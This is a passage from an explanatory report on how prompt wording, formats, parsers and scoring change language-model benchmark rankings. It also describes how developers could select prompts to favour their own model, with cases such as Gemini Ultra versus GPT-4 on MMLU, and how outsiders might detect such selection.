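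|---|---|---|---|
| LMENTRY | 10 | About 240 | 0.27 to 0.54 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 15 | About 175 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| BIG-bench Lite | 14 | 7 to 12 | 0.32 to 0.91 |

The rankings were much steadier on BIG-bench Hard, the closest of the three to an ordinary multiple-choice benchmark. Its tasks have a fixed set of answers, and Mizrahi and colleagues added an example of the answer format to every prompt. They also left out the five smallest models. The values for BIG-bench Hard lie between the two average correlations that Hua and colleagues found for four newer models on ARC, which were 0.30 under likelihood scoring and 0.92 when a language model graded the replies.

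Some pairs of instructions change the ranking much more. On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 under one instruction and ninth under another. In 15 of the 25 tasks with generated instructions, at least one pair of instructions had a negative tau, meaning that more pairs of models reversed their order than kept it. But 175 instructions make 15,225 pairs, and the most extreme pair is not representative of two instructions picked at random.

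Mizrahi and colleagues used only 100 questions per instruction, so sampling error may also have caused some of the swaps between models with similar scores. If exactly one of two models is right on 30 of those questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 5.5 points. A Friedman test found significant differences between instructions in 21 of the 25 tasks, but this doesn't rule out sampling error as the cause of the swaps. The test checks whether some instructions give higher scores across the models generally, and that effect cancels when models are compared.

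At least some of the interactions were too large to be chance. One LMENTRY task was to write a word without a given letter, and changing a single verb in the instruction had opposite effects on two sizes of Flan-T5:

| Instruction | Flan-T5-large | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Write a word that excludes the letter | 54% | 19% |
| Write a word that lacks the letter | 12% | 81% |

The smaller model went from leading by 35 points to trailing by 69. The accuracies are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests one question for each letter of the alphabet, but a 104-point swing is too large to be a sampling accident even with so few questions. Across all the instructions that allowed this substitution, it lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised Flan-T5-XL's by 46.

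In that puzzle, however, the verb defines the task, so a model that misreads "lacks" can't produce a right answer. The instruction on a multiple-choice test usually matters much less, since a model can work out what to do from a question followed by four options. This may be another reason rankings were steadier on BIG-bench Hard. Mizrahi and colleagues marked those answers by exact string matching, so some of the remaining interaction could have come from right answers in the wrong form.

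They concluded that one instruction isn't enough to compare models and proposed several summary measures over many.

### Wording combined with labels, order and examples

Mizrahi and colleagues mostly changed the instruction and kept the rest of the prompt the same. An evaluator also chooses the option labels, the order of the options and the number of solved examples, and an instruction that works well for a model with lettered options may not work well with numbered ones. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varied all of these together. It combined 13 instruction phrasings with six kinds of option label, seven separators, six option orders, and either five solved examples or none, for a total of 6,552 prompts per question.

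They drew 100 questions from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets, including ARC and the subjects of MMLU, and published more than 250 million replies from small open models in the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families. They took the option closest in meaning to each reply as the model's answer, so the score didn't depend on the reply following a set format.

For each phrasing, they averaged a model's accuracy over all 504 combinations of the other features. Mistral-7B's average still differed by about 8 points between its best and worst phrasings. Because of the averaging, one set of labels or one option order can't explain this difference. But the difference combines a wording effect that Mistral shares with other models and one specific to Mistral, and only the specific effect could change its rank.

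The effect of option labels depended on the model. OLMoE got its highest score with Greek letters, while Mistral got its third highest with them.

OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a passage, ranged from 1% to 99%, but this range probably has little to do with wording. A score of 1% is so far below chance that it must have a systematic cause. One of the option orders put the correct answer first every time, and a model that always picks the same position would score close to 100% or close to zero depending on where the correct answer was.

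Solved examples consistently reduced the variation, but accuracy still varied by more than 20 points on the datasets for which Habba and colleagues plot the comparison.

### Twelve models, 26 configurations and four winners

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of how evaluation settings change a ranking. It tested 12 open instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Every model answered the same 3,679 four-option questions: 1,000 each from ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, and 679 from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

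Parupudi combined four prompt templates for generated answers with six option orders, giving 24 configurations. Two more configurations used length-corrected cloze scoring, which option order does not affect. The models always generated the most probable next token, up to a limit of eight tokens. None of the configurations was designed to cause errors.

Four models came first under at least one configuration:

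| Template | Labels | First place | Winner's accuracy | Lead, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Question:" before the question, then "Answer with the letter only:" | A. | Gemma-4-31B in all 6 orders | 87.3–88.6% | 158–206 |
| "The correct option is" after the options | (A) | Gemma-4-31B in all 6 orders | 81.5–82.5% | 187–240 |
| "Question:" before the question, then "Answer (1-4):" | 1. | Qwen3-14B in all 6 orders | 60.1–62.8% | 91–292 |
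| "Read carefully and pick the single best choice." first, then "Your choice:" | A) | Gemma-4-31B in 4 orders, Qwen3-14B in 2 | 74.2–75.4% | 7–27 |
| Cloze, "Answer:" after the question | None | Llama-3.3-70B | 61.0% | 1 |
| Cloze, with "Question:" added | None | Mixtral-8x7B | 60.5% | 3 |

Each lead is measured against the second-place model. Sampling error can't easily explain the leads under the first three templates, which make up 18 of the 26 configurations. Under the fourth template and under cloze scoring, first place was close to a tie. The evidence that the settings can change which model ranks first therefore comes mainly from the first three rows, where Gemma-4-31B led by at least 158 questions with letters and Qwen3-14B led by at least 91 with digits.

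Parupudi used the first template, with the options in the benchmarks' own order, as the reference. Across the other 25 configurations, the average tau with the reference ranking was 0.42, so on average about 29% of the 66 pairs of models switched order. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy ranged from 31% to 89%.

Mixtral rose from 11th place under the reference configuration to first under one cloze configuration, even though its accuracy fell from 62.9% to 60.5%. It rose because the models ranked above it lost more accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 83.2% to 60.4%, and Gemma-4-31B dropped to ninth or tenth place under cloze scoring.

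### How much of this was wording

The comparison between the first and fourth templates doesn't isolate the effect of instruction wording. Gemma-4-31B won under all six option orders with one template and under only four with the other. In the appendix, which prints the templates, the first ends with "Answer with the letter only:" and the fourth never mentions a letter, but the fourth also labels the options "A)" instead of "A." and omits "Question:". The main text contradicts the appendix by describing the fourth template as the one that explicitly asks for the answer letter.

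The result matches the formula well. In the original option order, Gemma-4-31B fell from 88.0% to 75.1% between the two templates, and Qwen3-14B fell from 79.9% to 74.8%. The loss of about five points common to both models cancels out. Gemma lost almost eight points more than Qwen, which erased nearly all of its eight-point lead and left it ahead by 14 questions. In two of the other option orders, Gemma's additional loss exceeded its lead, and Qwen won by 10 and 22 questions.

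Those small leads are weak evidence of a reversal. The largest lead under the fourth template was 27 questions, and the standard error of the lead is about 23 if exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of the 3,679 questions. The six option orders aren't six independent tests, because they use the same questions. The data do show that Gemma-4-31B led Qwen3-14B by at least 158 questions under the first template and was level with it under the fourth.

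The losses may reflect how replies were scored rather than the models' ability to answer the questions. Parupudi's parser looked for a standalone letter from A to D in the first eight tokens and counted the answer as wrong if it found none. A model that began with a few words of explanation could use up those tokens before giving a letter. The parser also converted the reply to capitals before searching it, so the "a" in "This is a" would have counted as a choice of A. The published data include how often each model's replies were unreadable, but the paper doesn't separate these from wrong answers. Gemma-4-31B may just have needed an instruction to reply with only the letter.

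The switch from letters to digits has the same problem. Parupudi treats the two templates as differing only in their labels, but the closing cue also changes, from an instruction to answer with only the letter to "Answer (1-4):".

The two cloze templates are the only pair that differ just in wording, and the only difference is the word "Question:". Without it, Llama-3.3-70B led Mixtral by one question, but adding it put Llama three questions behind. This shift of four questions out of 3,679 reversed their order at the top of the table.

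To compare the kinds of change, Parupudi varied one at a time from the reference configuration and counted only the questions that a model got right under every variant. The first row is the average of the reference scores, for comparison:

| What varied | Variants | Average accuracy that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 75.2% |
| Option order | 6 | 59.8% |
| Prompt template | 4 | 39.6% |
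| Scoring method | 3 | 31.4% |
| Everything | 26 | 10.8% |

Changing the scoring method caused the largest losses in nine of the 12 models, even though it had the fewest variants. This agrees with the older results on likelihood scoring. However, cloze scoring removes the options from the prompt, so changing the scoring method also changed the task. The measure also counts every answer that a model loses, including losses that all the models share, so it measures how unstable the answers are, not how unstable the ranks are. The row for templates mixes wording with labels, so it can't support the paper's statement that scoring matters more than "the prompt wording".

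Parupudi also argues that results on stable questions don't support the order of neighbouring models. A question is stable for a pair if each model is right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26. Each neighbouring pair had between 72 and 336 stable questions. On these questions, the two models had identical results in five of the 11 pairs and differed on a single question in four more.

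The definition makes such a tie very likely, because a stable question can separate two models only if one is always right and the other always wrong. A model that doesn't know the answer to a four-option question will usually pick it at least once in 26 attempts. If it guessed independently each time, it would miss all 26 on only about one question in 1,800. The lack of differences on stable questions is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is meaningless, and Parupudi doesn't claim that the models are equally capable.

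Shorter tests made the choice of settings matter more. On random subsets of 100 questions, an average of 5.1 different models ranked first across the configurations, compared with four on the full set. When Parupudi chose the 100 questions that best separated strong models from weak ones, the average was 5.7. Part of the increase comes from sampling error, since with only 100 questions, chance results on a few can change which model ranks first.

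The paper acknowledges other limits. It used only two likelihood configurations, both cloze-style, and no leading commercial models. It also gave the models no solved examples or room to reason, both of which can make an instruction matter less. The correct answer to the TruthfulQA questions always came first in the reference order, and without these questions the number of winners falls from four to three.

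### Which models are most exposed

By the formula, a model is at risk of losing its place if another model has a similar average score and responds differently to the instruction. Parupudi's results for neighbouring models in the reference ranking show both conditions at work:

| Pair, higher model first | Gap under the reference, in points | Configurations that reversed it, of 26 |
|---|---|---|
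| Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3-14B | 0.1 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mixtral-8x7B | 1.3 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma-4-E4B | 4.8 | 12 |
| Gemma-4-31B, Llama-3.3-70B | 4.8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-4B | 5.2 | 1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 | 8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.2 | 0 |

Pairs of models about one point apart in accuracy reversed order under most configurations, and the pair eight points apart never did. Four pairs had gaps of about five points. Three of them reversed often, and each of those paired a Gemma model with a model from another family. The fourth paired two Qwen models and reversed once. Models with similar training may respond to a template in similar ways, so that the gap between them changes little, but one pair is weak evidence for that.

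Even a small average effect can change the ranking when scores are close together. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had 15 models summarise 850 EU legal documents under a generic, a standard and a detailed prompt. The median model's overall score varied by 0.034 across the three prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Yet some models moved by as many as seven places. The average tau between prompts was 0.68, which means that about one in six pairs of models changed order.

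Models changed places because the gaps between them were small compared with the effect of the prompt. The fifteen models' scores spanned 0.242, so neighbouring models were 0.017 apart on average, half the amount by which a change of prompt moved the median model's score. The reversals came mostly in the middle of the table, where the scores were closest, while the strongest and weakest groups stayed apart. Some of the movement was shared, since the average score rose by 0.021 from the generic to the detailed prompt. The models were writing summaries, not answering multiple-choice questions, and a detailed prompt that lists the required sections helps a model more than a rewording would. The paper also prints the generic prompt as "Translate the following text", presumably a slip for "Summarise".

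On a multiple-choice leaderboard, the closest scores could just as well be at the top, because the best models differ by only fractions of a point once they get nearly everything right.

Larger models' accuracy isn't reliably less sensitive to prompt format. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on five sets of multiple-choice questions about images in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*. They kept the instruction fixed and varied the option labels, the punctuation around them and the separators between options, which gave 48 formats. They also rotated the options to remove the effect of their order. Depending on the format, LLaVA-OV ranked anywhere from second-last to first on the A-OKVQA dataset, and its accuracy varied by nearly 50 points. The ranking on HRBench-4K hardly changed.

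They then tested larger models on one dataset, V*Bench:

| Pair | Gap between average accuracies, in points | Range of each model across formats, in points | Formats in which the smaller model won, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B and 7B | 3.1 | 2.7 and 9.1 | 7 |
| Gemma-3, 27B and 4B | 10.7 | 5.9 and 3.9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, mini and nano | 10.4 | 4.2 and 4.2 | 0 |

The larger Gemma model was more sensitive than the smaller one but never lost to it, because the gap between them was too wide.

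Rosenthal and colleagues traced part of the interaction to how models split text into tokens. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A" that the model must give as its answer never appears in the prompt. Formats that caused this split lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 43 points on average and raised Phi-4's by 4. Gemma-3's tokenizer always kept the letter separate, and its accuracy varied least among the seven models. This effect comes from formatting rather than instruction wording, but it shows how a choice that looks harmless can hurt some models and not others.

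For leading commercial models, the best evidence of unequal shifts comes from tests that change the questions rather than the instruction. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the text of questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, without changing the correct answers. The worst kind of paraphrase lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.7 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.4. A five-point difference would be enough to reverse the order of many pairs of models on a leaderboard. However, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and each prompt was run only once, so the effect of the paraphrase can't be separated from random variation between runs. Across all the changes tested, which included typing errors and stray characters, a single change altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases.

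*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) reworded instructions in a test of whether models obey them. Different wordings of the same requirements reversed the order of between 7% and 24% of the pairs among 11 recent models. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. That test, like the puzzle about missing letters, measures only whether models obey the instruction, so the same models would probably change rank less on a multiple-choice benchmark with a tolerant parser.

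There is also evidence that much of the effect of rewording is shared across models. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchDrift, a tool that rewords the questions but not the instruction. The researchers tried 32 kinds of rewording on eight open models, using questions from MMLU and two mathematics benchmarks. The models lost 12% of their correct answers when white space was added and 49% when a problem was broken into a series of smaller questions. The researchers also ranked the kinds of rewording by how much they harmed each model, and the average Spearman correlation between two models was 0.77. But this correlation depends only on the order of the rewordings. Two models with the same order could still lose very different numbers of answers, and that difference would change their ranks.

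## Choosing the wording to favour a model

When two models respond differently to an instruction, whoever picks the instruction can influence which ranks higher. A developer announcing a new model often writes the prompts, runs the rival models and chooses the parser. The developer also has a stake in the result because leaderboard rank goes along with commercial adoption, as *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes.

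Prompt selection means trying several wordings and reporting the score from one of them. It is metric gaming if the score or rank rises without a matching gain in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

### The best of several wordings

The simplest way to use this freedom is to try $K$ wordings on one's own model and publish the highest score. Suppose the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The best score then exceeds the average one by an expected

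$$G_K = \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, K \, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{K-1}\, dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw falls below $z$. Any of the $K$ wordings can be the one that reaches $z$, and the other $K-1$ must all fall below it. If $\sigma$ is 2 points, the gains are:

| Wordings tried | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
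|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, in points | 0 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 5.0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts, so a developer doesn't need a large search.

If the developer uses the best of ten wordings for its own model and one average wording for a rival, its lead grows by 3.1 points. If the rival gets the worst of ten wordings, the lead grows by 6.2 points. If both models get their best of ten, the gains cancel as long as the models are equally sensitive to wording. A rival whose scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point across wordings would gain 1.5 points, so trying ten wordings for each model still favours the more sensitive one.

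Real wordings don't fit these assumptions exactly. Ten near-copies of one instruction offer fewer than ten independent chances at a high score. Scores may also be skewed. If nine wordings give 80% and a tenth gives 40% because the parser fails, the standard deviation is 12 points, but the best wording beats the average by only 4 points, while the formula would predict about 18.

Even so, 3 points can move a model several places when scores are close. When NIST, the US standards agency, evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, it compared seven models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five scored between 89.0% and 90.2%. DeepSeek R1 came sixth with 87.5%, and an extra 3.1 points would have put it first.

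The scores of such models probably don't vary by 2 points across wordings, though. In Ku's law-exam experiment, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 each varied by only 0.2 points across three prompts. That range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.1, so choosing the best of ten wordings would add about 0.2 points to a model's score, about half the 0.4-point gap between the top two models in NIST's table.

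An outsider can't detect this kind of selection by repeating the test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), which is about researchers who use language models to analyse data, points out that the reported configuration may well give similar results again, even if someone chose it for its result. The published score also doesn't show how many other wordings the developer tried.

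An outsider who can run the model can do a better test by writing about 20 reasonable wordings and checking where the published score falls among the results. One score above the median means little, because half of all unselected scores would also be above it. If a developer's scores beat the median on all of ten unrelated benchmarks, chance is a poor explanation, since that would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. The test would still not show whether the developer searched for a good prompt or simply wrote one.

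### How much of the gain is luck

A wording can come first because the model really does better with it, or because it happened to suit the particular questions in the test. Only the first kind of advantage carries over to new questions. Let $\sigma_w^2$ be the variance in scores that comes from real differences between wordings, and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance that comes from the choice of questions. The observed variance is their sum, and if both parts are normally distributed, the gain that survives on new questions is on average

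$$G_{\text{lasting}} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, G_K$$

Suppose two wordings typically give different results on 8% of questions, with one leading to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. By the same reasoning as for two models, the gap between the wordings' scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.08N}$ questions on a test of $N$ questions. Half of that variance belongs to each wording. For an observed standard deviation of 2 points and ten wordings, the expected gain of 3.1 points divides as follows:

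| Test | Questions | Lasting gain, in points | Luck, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| An invented test | 1,000 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| MMLU | 14,079 | 3.1 | Less than 0.1 |

Half of the advantage a model gains from the chosen wording on GPQA Diamond would disappear on new questions. On MMLU, nearly all of it would remain, but only for people who use that wording.

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, examined how often the best prompt changes with the questions. They wrote 20 prompts that differed in phrasing, reasoning guidance and output constraints, and ran them on three small open models. They drew five random samples of questions from MMLU and from GSM8K, at sizes of 50, 100 and 200. These are the results for 200 MMLU questions:

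| Model | Average Spearman correlation between two samples' prompt rankings | Different winning prompts in five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.60 | 5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.82 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 4 |

For Mistral, a different prompt ranked first in every sample. For Qwen2.5-7B, four different prompts ranked first, even though its prompt rankings were quite similar across samples. Du and colleagues explain that the order changes mainly among prompts with similar average scores, while clearly poor prompts rank low every time. Avoiding a bad prompt therefore brings a real gain, but any further gain from choosing the top prompt among several good ones may be mostly luck.

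To remove this luck from the score, they also chose the prompt with the highest average on four of the samples, measured its accuracy on the fifth, and repeated this until each sample had served as the test. With 200 MMLU questions, the chosen prompts averaged 56.8% for Mistral, 66.7% for Phi-3-mini and 67.9% for Qwen2.5-7B on the samples left out. Their tables don't give the accuracy on the samples used to choose the prompts, so how much luck would raise the score is unknown.

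Du and colleagues then tried a more cautious rule, which penalises prompts whose scores vary between samples. On 200 MMLU questions it raised each model's held-out accuracy by at most half a point, and on 100 questions it lowered Mistral's by 2.4 points. Five samples are too few to tell these differences from chance.

Outsiders can apply the same idea if they have new questions of the same kind. If a model's score drops on the new questions under the published wording while rivals' scores stay about the same, that suggests the original score was partly luck. The drop could also mean that the model saw the original questions in training.

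### Leaving rivals on a worse prompt

A developer can also raise one model's rank by choosing its instruction carefully and neglecting the instructions for the others. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) measured the size of this effect for embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can compare it with other texts. Many of these models accept a short instruction before the text. MTEB, the main benchmark for embedding models, lets contributors set their own model's instruction.

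Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six models with up to 0.6 billion parameters on 11 datasets. Three language models wrote the prompts, about 40 for each dataset after the removal of near-duplicates. The ranking used Borda scores, which give a model a point for each rival that it beats on a dataset. To show the uncertainty, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen resampled the datasets and prompts 1,000 times. The table gives each model's average rank:

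| Model | Default prompts for all | Own best prompts, rivals' default | Own best prompts, rivals' worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| e5-large | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| bge-large | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| bge-base | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| bge-small | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

Any of the six models could rank first or nearly first if its rivals ran under their worst prompts. When the rivals kept their default prompts, the largest rise was 1.4 places, so the rivals' prompts mattered more than the model's own. The paper's main text reports a larger rise with the rivals at their defaults, in which bge-large moves from fifth to third and overtakes e5-large, but in the resampled results bge-large stays behind e5-large on average.

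MTEB contributors control only their own model's prompt, so none of them could produce the results in the last column. Someone who runs every model for a launch announcement could, but giving every rival the worst of 40 prompts would take deliberate effort.

The models that gained most also started with unsuitable prompts. All three BGE models had a default instruction about searching for relevant passages, even on a dataset where the task was to classify the sentiment of tweets, so a better prompt there corrects a poor setup. The generated prompts also differed in content, not just phrasing. On a dataset of Amazon reviews, Qwen3 scored 93.1% with a prompt that named the task, counterfactual detection, and 67.0% with one that asked only for a classification label.

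Most models' reported MTEB scores tended to exceed their median score over the generated prompts. Developers could have caused this by choosing the prompts that scored best, but training a model with its default prompt would probably have the same effect. The BGE models' reported scores were well below their usual range on several datasets.

The experiment shows how prompt selection can change a ranking, but it can't be used to estimate how much selection could change a ranking on a multiple-choice test, because embedding models don't write answers and are scored differently.

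Neglected baselines also appear in research on reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined papers from 2025 that claimed gains from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good answers. They compared the accuracy each paper reported for the model before training with the accuracy it could reach with fixes such as the correct prompt format, better answer parsing and an adequate limit on reply length. If the starting score is too low, the training appears to achieve more than it did. Their main example was mathematics with free-form answers, but the same mistake is possible on a multiple-choice test.

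Failing to look for a wording that suits rival models is easier to detect than searching for the best wording for one's own. Other people can usually run the rival models, and the rivals' developers have often published scores. If a launch table gives a rival 80% on a test where its developer reported 86%, readers can tell that the two runs differed in some way.

### One wording for everyone, chosen afterwards

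Using the same prompt for every model looks fair, but an evaluator can still choose that prompt after seeing the results. Only the interaction between model and wording helps here. If two models' scores both have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across wordings, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the standard deviation of the gap is

$$\sigma_{\text{gap}} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

If $\sigma$ is 2 points and both models are tested on the same ten wordings, choosing the wording most favourable to one model widens its lead by an average of 4.4 points when the two models' scores are uncorrelated, 3.1 when the correlation is 0.5, and 1.9 when it is 0.8. Using the same prompt for every model limits the evaluator's freedom only if the models respond similarly to wording. In Parupudi's experiment, four models each came first under at least one configuration, so an evaluator could have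 named any of the four as the best and truthfully stated that every model had the same settings.

To detect this, an outsider has to rerun all the models under other wordings. The prompt itself may look entirely ordinary.

### A parser that suits one model

An evaluator can try several parsers on the same saved replies without running any model again. Ten wordings and three parsers make 30 combinations. If their scores were independent draws with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would beat the average by 4.1 points. The scores aren't independent, but a parser can change a score by far more than 2 points. Qwen-3 32B lost almost 24 points because its replies contained more than the parser was written to handle.

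A developer whose model always ends with a bare letter could therefore choose a strict parser, describe it accurately and benefit when rival models lose points for formatting. The choice would even seem rigorous. A developer whose model tends to write long replies would prefer a lenient parser.

Anyone can rescore published replies with another parser and see whether the ranking changes. If the evaluator publishes only the share of readable replies, a low share for one model is a warning, though this measure would not have exposed Qwen-3 32B's losses. Readers can learn nothing about the parser from an accuracy score alone.

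### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

The best-known dispute over different protocols dates from December 2023, when Google announced its Gemini models. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% on MMLU and was the first model to pass the 89.8% estimated for human experts. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It’s Better Than GPT-4?* pointed out that the launch blog post compared this score with GPT-4's 86.4%, which came from a different method.

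OpenAI itself reported GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU, using a prompt with five solved examples. Google got Gemini Ultra's 90.04% by having the model write 32 chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them agreed on an answer, Google counted that answer. Otherwise, it used the model's most likely answer without reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using MMLU's validation questions.

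The report and its appendix give both models' scores under four protocols:

| Protocol | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| Most likely answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 points |
| 32 chains of reasoning, no fallback | 85.0% | About 87.3% | GPT-4 by about 2.3 points |
| 32 chains of reasoning with the fallback | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra by 2.75 points |

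Gemini Ultra led only under the last protocol. Sampling error can't explain the reversal. If exactly one of the models was right on 15% of MMLU's questions, the standard error of the lead would be about a third of a percentage point.

Switching from five solved examples to the last protocol raised Gemini Ultra's score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by 0.9. The gain depended heavily on the model, but this is weak evidence about wording because the two protocols differed in whether the model reasoned, how many replies it wrote and how the evaluator combined them. Most of Gemini Ultra's gain came with the fallback, since 32 chains of reasoning alone had raised its score to only 85.0%.

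The comparison in Google's announcement was misleading, but the report printed both models' scores under both main protocols side by side, with each protocol labelled, so any reader could find the mismatch. The Decoder, a technology news site, found it at the time and noted that the main presentation left these figures out. Google had also tuned the fallback on validation questions, which is a proper way to keep luck out of a test score.

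Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, responded within days by running GPT-4 with an elaborate prompting method called Medprompt+. The Decoder reported that GPT-4 scored 90.10%, just above Gemini Ultra. This comparison was no fairer, because Gemini Ultra had not been tested with the same method. Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* observed that Microsoft could not have run that test because it had no access to the model. Readers could see that the protocols differed, but only Google could find out what Gemini Ultra would have scored with Microsoft's method.

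### Training on the template

A developer can also fit the model to the prompt by training it on thousands of questions in a benchmark's exact template. This teaches the model where to put the answer letter and how to end its reply, so its score under that template can rise even if it has learned nothing about the subjects. Chandak and colleagues raise the possibility that part of the apparent reasoning gain from reinforcement learning on mathematics comes from practice with the evaluation format.

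Training on a benchmark's own data is a stronger way to favour a model than choosing the wording. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calls this benchmark-specific training and examines how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to put a chosen model first. In Google's report, only a hundred extra training steps on web pages that matched HellaSwag's training set brought Gemini Ultra to 96.0% on that benchmark's validation questions, with one solved example in the prompt. Google instead reported 87.8%, from a version of the test with ten solved examples and without the contaminated data. The higher figure would have passed the 95.3% reported for GPT-4.

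An outsider can check whether a model was trained on the template by rewording the instruction and keeping the same questions. If one model's score falls far more than the others', that model probably depends on the original template. Writing new questions in the original template can help detect training on the questions. Neither test shows whether a developer intended to raise the model's ranking, because many public training sets contain questions in the standard MMLU format, and the developer may have used them for other reasons.

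### Intent and effect

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen use "prompt hacking" to mean selectively reporting one favourable prompt while following the submission rules and leaving the model unchanged. They credit the term to Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), but that paper is a better source for the idea than for the phrase. Originally titled *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* (a later version is titled *Performance Manipulation*), it defines benchmark hacking as tuning a model to score well on certain criteria without faithfully solving the intended problem.

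Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model of contests in which participants divide their effort between creative work and mechanical tuning. In this model, competition leads the weaker participants to do more tuning but not more creative work. Trying one wording after another would count as tuning, but their data come from machine-learning contests held between 2010 and 2021 and do not involve prompts.

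The phrase "prompt hacking" dates back to at least 2023, when *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* warned that researchers could easily "prompt hack" an experiment by trying many prompts and reporting only favourable results. *Risk or Chance?* (2024) and *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) used the phrase in a similar sense. All three compare the practice to p-hacking, in which researchers try many statistical analyses and report the ones that give a significant result. They discuss studies that use a language model as a research tool, where the prompt can affect the conclusion.

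*Prompt-Hacking* suggests that researchers may favour a model in this way without being aware of it, and Kostiuk and Enevoldsen say the same of developers who report the prompt that worked best during development. Suppose a team expects its new model to score about 85% and gets 70%. The team reads the replies, finds that the parser missed many of them, rewrites the instruction and gets 86%. A rival scores 80% under the old instruction, which looks plausible, so nobody reads its replies. The comparison favours the team's model because the team looked for and corrected parsing errors only in that model's results, even though each step was reasonable and the team didn't intend to mislead anyone.

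Wording that favours a model has the same effect on the ranking whether or not the developer intended it to. Intent matters for judging the developer's conduct, but readers of a leaderboard need to know how the developer chose the prompts, and they can rarely infer intent from a score.

There are good reasons to choose a prompt for each model. A shared prompt isn't neutral if it causes a fault in one of the models, as happened with Qwen3-14B in Verma's chat-template test. Users also adapt their prompts to the model they have. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen note that users of an embedding model can gain up to 10 percentage points by trying a few task-specific prompts, with almost no effort, and a benchmark that forbids this may underestimate the performance they will get.

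The defence is strongest if the developer chooses the prompt using questions outside the test set, so that luck in the selection doesn't inflate the reported score, and puts the same effort into choosing prompts for rival models. It also helps if people will use the model with that prompt, for example because the documentation recommends it. The defence fails if the developer compares 20 working prompts on the test questions, keeps the best and leaves every rival on a default. The published lead then combines a difference between models with a difference in effort, which makes the comparison unfair even if the result is accurately called the model's "best performance".

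### Documented cases from 2025 and 2026

The clearest admission of benchmark manipulation in this period concerns Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. The team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder also reported, so this case involved selecting models rather than wordings.

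Another case involves Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users write the prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous replies. Companies therefore had no instruction to choose, but *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts Singh and colleagues' finding that some privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best one. The best-of-$K$ arithmetic applies here too, with variants in place of wordings.

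There is no documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a developer deliberately raised a multiple-choice score through wording alone. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the published result would not show that a developer had tried 20 instructions and reported only one. The Llama 4 case became public because outsiders could compare the released model with the claims made for it, and LeCun confirmed it months later.

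## Evaluation rules that limit the choice of wording

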